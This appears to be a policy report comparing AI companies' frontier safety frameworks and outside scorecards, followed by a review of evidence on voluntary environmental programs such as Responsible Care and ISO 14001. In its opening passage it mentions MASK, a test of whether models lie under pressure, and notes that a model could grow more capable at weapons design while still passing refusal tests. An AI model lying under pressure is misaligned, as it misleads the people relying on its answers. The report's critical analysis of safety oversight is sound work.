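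xAI is firmer about ordinary releases, where it gives two numbers. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. Few other frameworks have anything as easy to check. But the first number measures how well xAI's refusals and filters work, and the second measures honesty. A model could become far more skilled at designing weapons without failing either test, so long as it kept refusing to help.

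METR nevertheless credits xAI with capability thresholds because of its "may utilize" sentence. xAI names tests of dangerous knowledge, including one on practical virology, but sets no limit on the scores. The LessWrong forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the two release limits "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence of safety. That seems right for the honesty limit, which a model could meet while lying in 49% of cases. The limit on restricted questions has some value, though allowing one answer in twenty is permissive when users can keep asking.

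Discretion is common in the fuller frameworks too. Google DeepMind's has all nine elements, but the passage METR cites for both kinds of halt describes when the company would consider a risk acceptable. The passage introduces those conditions with "for example" and lets the company accept weaker security than the framework recommends if the company judges that level adequate. Microsoft says more plainly that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including pauses, and that it was often unclear who had the final say.

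A framework with fewer elements can also be more specific about the ones it has. Naver, whose framework has five elements, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Amazon, whose framework has eight, says it evaluates models "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before release. Naver's schedule is only a goal, which weakens it, but the three-month interval gives outsiders something specific to check.

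Even Meta's detailed text leaves a large gap. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, objected that "uniquely enable" left unclear whether a model would count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could make the same attack possible. Meta's glossary suggests that it would not, since a model reaches the critical tier only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A rival's release could therefore keep a dangerous Meta model out of the critical tier, where development stops. On a literal reading, the model would not fit the high tier either, because that tier is for models that do not make a scenario possible. Meta would presumably put it in the high tier anyway and withhold it from release, but the framework leaves that decision to Meta's senior staff.

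## How have outside raters scored the frameworks, and do they agree?

Outside raters have given the frameworks low marks. In the most detailed study, SaferAI scored twelve frameworks. The best got 34%, and the median was 18%. In 2026, a Future of Life Institute expert panel gave no framework better than a B-. Anthropic came first both times. The raters mostly agree about which companies lead and what the documents lack, but less about the companies in the middle. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute's panel worked partly from material that SaferAI had gathered.

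### How a framework becomes a percentage

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study, scored each document against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, and each group supplies a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet, and how it works out the ways they could lead to harm.
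- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements call for which safeguards.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and how the company checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who checks them and what the public learns.

SaferAI scores each framework on each criterion as 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the practice, 50% means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means an exemplary approach. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the results for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that thinks a score is unfair can dispute the reasoning behind it.

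The criteria on risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, show how scores are averaged. The first requires a company to at least describe its tolerance in words for each kind of danger. A scenario is enough, or a number of deaths for biological weapons. A stricter criterion also requires probabilities, and the strictest requires both severity and probability as numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists the scores that five companies had received by July 2025. Meta scored 90% on the first criterion and 0% on the other two, for an average of 30%.

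That average makes up 80% of the score for setting a tolerance. The other 20% depends on how the company chose the tolerance. Meta got nothing for that part, so its score fell to 24%. Setting a tolerance is worth 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is itself a quarter of the total. Meta therefore got about two of a possible nine points on this topic for its careful list of outcomes it wants to prevent.

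xAI's draft framework had scored 57% for setting a tolerance, far more than Meta's, because SaferAI gave it credit for putting numbers on the risk. xAI replaced the draft in August. In the later study, as Stelling and colleagues report, no company reached 25%.

### The twelve totals

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
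| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
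| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **21%** | **17%** | **16%** | **18%** |

These totals are for the 2025 frameworks, including the version Anthropic issued that May. SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the table may not match the current standings.

Small differences between the totals mean little. The 65 criteria are worth about 1.5 points each on average, so raising a framework's score on one from 25% to 50% adds roughly 0.4 points to its total. Three such increases would erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could score some passages differently. They also revised their scores until little disagreement remained, so the published figures don't show how far apart two independent scorers would have been.

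The table is safer to read as three bands. Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead, seven companies scored between 16% and 24%, and Magic, Naver and Cohere scored 11% or below.

Frameworks with similar total scores can also have very different strengths. Microsoft has one of the three lowest scores for identifying risks but the third highest for treating them with safeguards. xAI does about as well as Google DeepMind on identification but gets only 5% for treatment, the lowest score of the twelve.

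### What a company could score by copying its rivals

To test whether scores are low because nobody yet knows how to do better, Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling". They took the highest score that any of the twelve frameworks received on each criterion and combined these scores with the usual weights. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

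(The study's abstract has 51% instead. The difference comes from risk analysis and evaluation, where one table has a ceiling of 39% and another has 28%. The lower number is the same as OpenAI's actual score in that group, so it looks like the best single company's score, entered by mistake.)

The ceiling is a good but incomplete answer to the excuse. It shows that for each practice, some company was willing to put a certain promise in writing, but not that one company could carry out all the promises together, or even that the companies have kept the ones they made. Taking the best of twelve scores also favors any that were too generous, so the true ceiling is probably a little lower.

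The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. One governance criterion is whether a company has a dedicated executive risk officer. The median score on it is zero, and only Anthropic documents a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies also score zero on involving internal auditors. These scores are harder to excuse than the low ones for risk analysis, because a company can appoint a risk officer or involve its auditors without solving any open problem in AI research, and banks have done both for decades.

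Companies cannot get better at finding unknown risks by copying one another, because none scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of danger not already on its list. Amazon and G42 came closest, by indicating that attacks on their own models might reveal new risks. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its threat scenarios were, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company is focusing on the right risks.

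### Grades from a panel

SaferAI rates the framework documents, whereas the Future of Life Institute rates companies. The institute's Summer 2026 index scores nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One domain, with four indicators, covers safety frameworks. The others include risk assessment, current harms and governance.

Seven reviewers graded the evidence. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer gave letter grades only in the domains they knew well, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. Each domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the domain scores, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

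| Company | Framework grade, 2026 | Overall score, 2026 | SaferAI total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | C- | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | No framework |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | No framework |
| xAI | D | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No framework |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No framework |

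The overall numerical scores are more reliable than the letter grades. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. OpenAI's score is 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

The reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited it with clear definitions, an officer responsible for the policy, and outside checks on whether the company follows it. They praised Google DeepMind for tying its security levels to a scale from the research organization RAND. They credited Meta for its threat modelling but marked it down over chemical and biological risks. They found some useful thresholds in xAI's framework, but it gave nobody defined authority to act on them.

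Four of the nine companies had no framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so DeepSeek's F doesn't reflect the policy it published in December. Z.ai and Alibaba also had no framework, but each got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams and partly because they signed general safety pledges. xAI, which had a framework, got a D, only one step higher.

### Two smaller scorecards

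The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories days after the February 2025 deadline. In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, Anthropic again came first, with a B-, and six companies got an F. It judged that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. The six Fs probably went to the six original signatories that METR does not credit with a framework, although The Midas Project's announcement does not list them.

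By METR's count, ten of the sixteen Seoul signatories had published frameworks, but the Midas Project judged that only six had fully met their commitments. Its test was stricter because the commitments require more than publishing a framework. It found vague and incomplete risk thresholds in all the frameworks, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

AI Lab Watch is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe and tracks what companies do to prevent one. His scorecard covers conduct and research as well as written policy. In one category, Stein-Perlman (2025) scored companies on their plans in case dangerous abilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard. Google DeepMind got 26%, Anthropic 14% and Microsoft 1%. OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek got 0%.

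OpenAI's zero is compatible with its second place in SaferAI's table, because a framework can specify tests and safeguards for the next model in great detail and still contain no plan for what to do if those safeguards stop working.

### Do the rankings match?

SaferAI and the institute both graded the frameworks of five companies. The two raters put nine of the ten possible pairs of companies in the same order. The exception is Meta and Google DeepMind. If the orders were random, agreement this close would occur about 4% of the time.

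The match is slightly worse with the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, from December 2025, which is closer in date to SaferAI's study. SaferAI ranked Meta ahead of xAI, but the December edition placed xAI fourth and Meta sixth of eight companies. The two had swapped places by the summer 2026 edition. The top three were the same in both editions and in July 2025, when the institute gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. Fortune (2025) reported that few of the companies' grades in the December edition were above a C.

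The raters agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead, but the order of the next three depends on who is rating and when. There is hardly any second opinion on the other seven companies in SaferAI's table (G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere), because the institute does not cover them. METR's list of elements offers a rough check. The six companies with all nine elements are also SaferAI's top six, though Microsoft scores only slightly higher than Amazon in SaferAI's table. Cohere comes last on both measures.

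The raters also agree about what the frameworks lack. SaferAI, the institute's reviewers and the Midas Project all said the thresholds were too vague for an outsider to apply, and the first two found little independent oversight. These shared criticisms are probably more useful than the rankings, because anyone can check them by looking in the frameworks for numerical thresholds and named auditors.

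### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI's table puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. The institute and AI Lab Watch both put Google DeepMind ahead, and AI Lab Watch's overall scores were 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta, according to Stelling and colleagues. They attribute the difference to what each rater counts. SaferAI scored only the frameworks, and Meta's has more explicit threat scenarios and more detailed promises about monitoring a model after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other raters also gave credit for safety research and model cards, which Google DeepMind publishes more of.

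SaferAI's past ratings support this explanation. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on research papers and system cards, and Google DeepMind came second. SaferAI then narrowed its scope to the frameworks, because a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned, and because large companies publish more. Google DeepMind fell behind OpenAI and Meta. Those companies had also written or revised frameworks in the meantime, so the change of scope may not be the only cause.

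It cannot fully explain the institute's grades either. In the framework domain, the institute's reviewers used the same four headings as SaferAI, yet they gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. They read newer versions of both documents, which may account for the difference. They could also choose their own weights, which could affect the ranking. Meta leads under three of SaferAI's four headings, while Google DeepMind leads in risk treatment by seven points. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the other headings shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be narrowly ahead.

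Readers could therefore prefer Google DeepMind's framework for its safeguards, or Meta's for specifying exactly what the company fears. SaferAI scored the two only one point apart, which is too small a difference to show which is better.

### Borrowed evidence and a conflict of interest

The Future of Life Institute's framework scores are not fully independent of SaferAI's, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters. The institute acknowledges that it took its four framework indicators, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI. Its reviewers did their own grading, but if SaferAI had overlooked or misread a passage in a framework, they could easily have repeated the error. For another domain, the institute used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research, so its overall scores are not independent of that scorecard either.

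SaferAI also has a conflict of interest. It helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in their notes. G42 ranks third because of its governance score of 38%, second only to Anthropic's. Its average across the other three groups would place it fifth.

SaferAI's advice could have raised G42's score even if the scorers didn't favour G42, because a framework written with advice from people who have a checklist will tend to contain the items on it. The advice may also have made the framework better, and METR did find all nine of its own elements there. Still, third place mainly indicates that G42's document resembles SaferAI's idea of a good one. Analyses that use SaferAI's totals to compare early and late publishers should check whether the result holds without G42.

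The institute is not neutral either. It has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its worries, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. This probably lowers all the companies' grades more than it changes their ranking. But a few indicators reward companies for agreeing or cooperating with the institute. One is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both are in the information-sharing domain, so they affect a company's overall score but not its framework grade.

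The five companies that answered the 2026 survey took the first five places overall. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may have given the reviewers more to credit. xAI, which had answered earlier surveys but not this one, fell from fourth place to seventh, though the reviewers also had other complaints about it, including the harm its products had done. The framework grade is a better guide to the frameworks than the overall ranking, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

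### Low compared with what?

A framework's percentage score depends heavily on the benchmark. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had earlier scored companies' safety policies against 42 practices that the UK government recommended, giving Anthropic 82%, Google DeepMind 75% and Amazon 58%. SaferAI gave later documents from the same companies 34%, 20% and 18%. Both raters put the three companies in the same order. That order is more trustworthy than the percentages, at least where the gaps between companies are wide.

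Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They chose it because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries, and they concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. When SaferAI published earlier ratings, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that companies were nowhere near having strong risk management. That is fair by the standards of airlines or nuclear plants, but those industries had decades of accidents to learn from. Some of the practices SaferAI looks for, such as estimating the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic, may not yet be possible with any confidence.

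Comparing AI developers with other industries could also be too lenient. An airline can learn from a crash and improve, but some of the disasters these frameworks cover might leave little opportunity to do so. A young industry has a good excuse for not knowing its risks precisely, but that doesn't make the risks smaller.

### A score for a text

SaferAI's scores are all based on what companies have written, and the institute's framework grades mostly are too. A company with excellent private practices could score badly because its cautious legal department published a vague framework, while one that ignores its written promises could score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and note that outsiders cannot tell the two companies apart without independent audits. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results.

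Their criteria also largely test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them so high that a model would already be dangerous before crossing them. It could also score well for promising an outside audit even if the auditor it hired knew nothing about AI. The institute has a similar problem because it has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

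SaferAI's defence is that its criteria cover things a company ought to say in public, so failing to say them is itself a fault. This is reasonable if the aim is accountability, because nobody can hold a company to a promise it has kept private. But the criteria are less useful for judging which developers are careful. Detailed promises can expose a company to legal liability, so a careful company might avoid them for the same reasons as a careless one. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. If so, some may improve their practices, but others may only learn what to write to get a better score.

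### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in the 2026 index and told Axios that the institute's approach penalizes open-source work. Its models have open weights, so businesses that use them can decide how to deploy them and add the safety controls they need. Mistral added that a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is also a risk, and that open models under independent scrutiny are the check on it.

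Some of this is fair, because a rater who gives credit for filters and usage monitoring will tend to favour companies that run their models on their own servers, and outsiders can study an open model in ways that OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow for theirs. But Mistral got an F in the framework domain because it promised a framework in 2024 and had not published one. A company that releases open weights can still write a framework, as DeepSeek showed in December when it set separate rules for releasing weights. Open weights make a framework more necessary, because customers can remove safety controls as well as add them.

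## What selection pattern did voluntary environmental programs show?

Researchers can measure what members of voluntary environmental programs actually did, which the framework scores don't capture. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government, so researchers can compare firms that joined a program with firms that didn't. In the best-studied program, the chemical industry's Responsible Care, members polluted more than non-members of similar size and type, and they cut their pollution no faster. But Responsible Care may have prevented many accidents, and several studies of ISO 14001, an environmental standard with outside auditors, found that members improved more than non-members.

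### Why a program might attract the wrong firms

A firm has reason to join a program when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which are mainly the work of meeting the rules and the risk of getting caught breaking them. The benefits can include customers, a better defense in court and less attention from the government. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned workplace safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, though their overall chance of an inspection was no lower.

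A dirty firm has more to fear from lawsuits and inspections, so these benefits may be worth more to it. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Clean firm | Dirty firm |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, without audits | 1 | 5 |
| Cost, without audits | 2 | 2 |
| **Decision** | **Stays out** | **Joins** |
| Benefit, with audits and expulsion | 4 | 6 |
| Cost, with audits and expulsion | 3 | 9 |
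| **Decision** | **Joins** | **Stays out** |

Without audits, both firms pay 2 for paperwork and meetings, and only the dirty firm finds that worthwhile. This is adverse selection, in which worse performers are more likely to join because membership improves their reputation at little cost. If auditors check members and the program expels those that fail, the dirty firm has to clean up to stay in, while the clean firm has little to fix. The clean firm also benefits more, because customers can treat membership as evidence of good performance.

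Audits alone may not be enough. If a firm can fail an audit without losing its membership or having the failure made public, membership costs a dirty firm little more than the paperwork and the auditor's fee.

Some good performers will join even a program with no audits. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, give the example of DuPont, which is so large that it could profit from improving the whole chemical industry's reputation even if other firms did nothing to help. The other firms could then free ride, benefiting from the better reputation without contributing to it.

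*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) sorts firms by whether they join a program and whether they clean up. Leaders do both, free riders do neither, "loners" clean up without joining, and "laggards" join without cleaning up. Laggards practice symbolic adoption, which means they take on the program's outward form, such as a written policy and a manager responsible for it, but run the factory as before. Membership could even make a firm less careful if it feels protected from lawsuits and protests.

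### Separating the program's effect from selection

Let A be the average emissions of firms that joined, and C the average emissions of firms that stayed out. Let B be what the joiners would have emitted if the program had never existed. Then:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

Anyone with the data can measure A − C, the gap between joiners and outsiders. A − B is the program's effect on its members, and B − C is selection, the gap that would have existed anyway. Here are two imaginary programs, with invented emissions in tonnes a year:

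| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: joiners, with the program | 110 | 80 |
| B: joiners, without the program | 130 | 80 |
| C: outsiders | 100 | 100 |
| Measured gap (A − C) | +10 | −20 |
| Effect on members (A − B) | −20 | 0 |
| Selection (B − C) | +30 | −20 |

Members of Program 1 pollute more than outsiders, although the program has cut their emissions by 20 tonnes. Members of Program 2 pollute much less than outsiders, but the program has not reduced their emissions. Someone who chose which program to copy by comparing members' emissions with outsiders' would mistakenly choose Program 2.

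Nobody can observe B, so researchers have to estimate it. They can compare how members and outsiders changed over time, which works if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They can match each member with an outsider that has similar recorded characteristics, which works if the two don't differ in ways the data leave out. Or they can look for an "instrument", something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't directly affect its pollution.

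Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain their instrument in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* with the example of Dow Chemical. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member. Nothing else has changed in Louisiana, so a change in pollution there is more likely to come from the program. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to its other plants, though they ran statistical checks for such problems.

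None of these methods fully accounts for a program's possible effects on outsiders. A program may spread better techniques to firms that have not joined, or turn activists' attention towards them. Comparing members with these firms would then understate how much good the program did.

### Responsible Care before the audits

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with an unfavorable view of the industry rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's main trade body, ratified Responsible Care, a program of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Every member of the association had to adopt it.

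The codes required certain activities but not specific results. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so, as King and Lenox point out, a firm could have complied by using less office paper. Firms assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the assessment. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short.

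King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Firms that emitted more than expected were more likely to be members in 1990. Larger firms, firms with familiar names and firms in dirtier lines of business were also more likely to be members.

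Firms with high emissions relative to their peers were moderately more likely to be members, but being in a dirty business mattered more. About 8.6% of the firms were members in 1990. By a rough calculation from the study's coefficients, a firm with that chance of membership would have had a 12% chance if its emissions relative to its peers were one standard deviation higher, or a 20% chance if instead its lines of business were one standard deviation dirtier.

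This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it appears. The association dates from 1872, and most of the 1990 members had presumably joined for its lobbying before Responsible Care existed. Firms that entered between 1991 and 1996 are a better test because they knew that joining meant taking part in the program. They too were dirtier than the firms that stayed out, but the relationship between pollution and membership was only about half as strong.

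Members did not clean up faster either. After 1990, nonmembers' yearly rate of emission reductions rose by about 11 percentage points, after adjusting for size and other differences, while members' rate rose by less than two. When King and Lenox measured emissions relative to each firm's sector, members again improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms. They are therefore more confident that the program brought no benefit than that it did harm.

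These results may have innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. They may also have produced more per worker, which would make them look dirtier for their size because King and Lenox had to measure a facility's size by its number of employees. King and Lenox consider it possible that the program led firms outside it to improve by drawing attention to them.

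The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the decade, so members could truthfully report great progress. The trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes similar figures. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and a 14% fall in greenhouse gas intensity. The figures cover only members, so they can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without the program.

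Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied their instruments to a longer period, from 1988 to 2001. In an early draft covering 2,735 plants, they found that members' plants had not reduced their pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the program. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7–9%. In the study published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase would offset nearly four years of reductions.

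The estimate evidently depends a good deal on the sample and the method, so 15.9% shouldn't be taken too literally. But neither version found a benefit on average. In the draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also compared results with and without the correction and concluded that selection was mainly by firms that had more difficulty cutting pollution, which supports the idea of adverse selection.

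### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found much more favorable results for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar nonmembers, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

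The larger estimate assumes that pressure from regulators over pollution makes a firm more likely to join but has no direct effect on accidents. This may be wrong, because a firm under such pressure may replace old equipment, and newer equipment might also be safer. Matching would understate the program's benefit if firms joined because they knew their plants were accident-prone in ways the data do not record. Both methods found a benefit, but these weaknesses make its size uncertain.

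One likely reason a program would reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbors. Firms therefore had a selfish reason to follow the safety codes, even with nobody checking. If so, a voluntary program without sanctions can still be useful where members don't know how to avoid harm to themselves, but it is much less promising where they know what to do and don't want to pay for it.

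### What outside audits changed

The industry overhauled Responsible Care in 2002. Its reply to King and Lenox, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), cited a modernized management system, a new security program with third-party verification, and the recognition that Responsible Care had just received at the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg. The program began requiring outside audits of its members' management systems three years later.

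*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, conference draft) reports that from 1996, members could volunteer for a peer review of their management systems, but not their emissions. Compulsory certification by accredited outside auditors started in 2005. Every member had to complete it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

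If the lack of audits had been the main problem, members should have begun to outperform nonmembers after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. There is no sign of a large improvement in either study, though a modest benefit could have gone undetected, especially for accidents, which are rare.

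One reason may be that auditors certified firms for having a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting mistakes, so a firm with modest goals and steady emissions could pass. Another may be that the law had come to require outsiders to do much of what members had promised, which left less room for the two groups to differ. According to the 2013 draft, American regulations covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

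In the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits this research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The criticism may well have helped bring about the audits, but the later measurements give little reason to think the audits were enough.

### ISO 14001

The International Organization for Standardization released ISO 14001 in 1996. A facility that adopts the standard writes an environmental policy, assigns responsibility for it, monitors its own performance and fixes what goes wrong. An outside auditor can then certify the facility's management system. Responsible Care modeled its certification on ISO 14001, and neither program limits emissions, so the two should in principle have similar effects.

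The results for ISO 14001 are nonetheless better. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining improved their compliance with government regulations. That is a real gain, though the program is meant to go beyond legal compliance. In a separate 2005 study, they found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Michael Toffel reached the same conclusion in 2006 using a different method. Vidovic and colleagues, in their 2013 draft, call these two studies the most systematic comparisons.

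Other evidence is less favorable. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, explain certification as a way for firms to reassure business partners who know little about them or fear that they will behave opportunistically. According to the 2013 draft's summary, they found that a certificate gave outsiders information about a firm's efforts to improve its management system, but that certification had a weak negative effect on emission improvements. Some earlier studies reported large benefits, but they relied on questionnaires, and some of the managers who rated the results had probably made the decision to seek certification themselves.

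Facilities may also differ in how seriously they take the standard. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, discusses superficial adoption as a kind of ceremony that satisfies the expectations of public authorities but has little connection with daily work. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared certified facilities and found better environmental performance where the quality of implementation was high. The average for certified facilities therefore depends on the mix of superficial and serious adopters in a study, which may partly explain why the studies disagree.

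### Can audits and sanctions explain the differences?

Sustainable Slopes, a program that the American ski industry launched in 2000, had no specific performance standards, outside audits or penalties. Rivera and de Leon (2004), in *Is Greener Whiter?*, compared ski areas in the western United States and found that members tended to have lower environmental ratings from an independent group than non-members. The study compared them at one point in time, so it measures A − C and cannot separate selection from the program's effect. But the program was probably too new to have made its members much worse, so selection is the more natural explanation. Rivera, de Leon and Koerber (2006) also found that members did not have better environmental performance overall.

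*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade associations' programs, including Responsible Care. It concluded that such programs are prone to adverse selection when they cannot credibly punish members that fall short.

The American nuclear industry is an example of self-regulation backed by a credible threat of punishment. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to assess its own plants. King and Lenox recount that the institute twice passed an assessment to the federal regulator, which made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents and described the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet". The industry's small size and limited competition may also explain some of that success.

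| Program | Outside checks | Penalty for failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Slopes | None | None | Members rated lower, later no better |
| Responsible Care to 2001 | None required | Expulsion, never used | No gain on pollution, fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Audits of management systems | Loss of membership, in principle | No detectable gain from the audits |
| ISO 14001 | Audits of management systems | Loss of certificate | Better compliance, mixed but mostly favorable on emissions |
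| Nuclear institute | Industry assessors, with a regulator behind them | Possible shutdown | Lower accident risk, in Rees's judgement |

The order is roughly what the theory predicts, with the best results where failure had the most serious consequences. Responsible Care after 2005 does not fit well, because its audits were much like those of ISO 14001 but seemingly brought no benefit. The difference may lie in who chose to be audited. A facility usually chooses to seek ISO 14001 certification, so the audit can deter those that would fail it. Responsible Care imposed audits on firms that were already members and had other reasons to stay, such as the association's lobbying. If so, part of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 may be favorable selection that the studies did not fully remove.

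The 33/50 Program, which the US Environmental Protection Agency ran until 1995 to reduce toxic releases, relied on participants to monitor themselves. Some researchers still found it quite effective, while others found no benefit. Audits and sanctions probably matter, but these programs are too few and differ in too many other ways to show how much.

### Early and late joiners

A program's membership can also change as it grows. The first firms to join take a risk on an untested program, and they often help to design it. Later, staying out may attract more notice than joining. Newcomers can share the reputation that earlier members built, so firms that mainly want that reputation have reason to wait.

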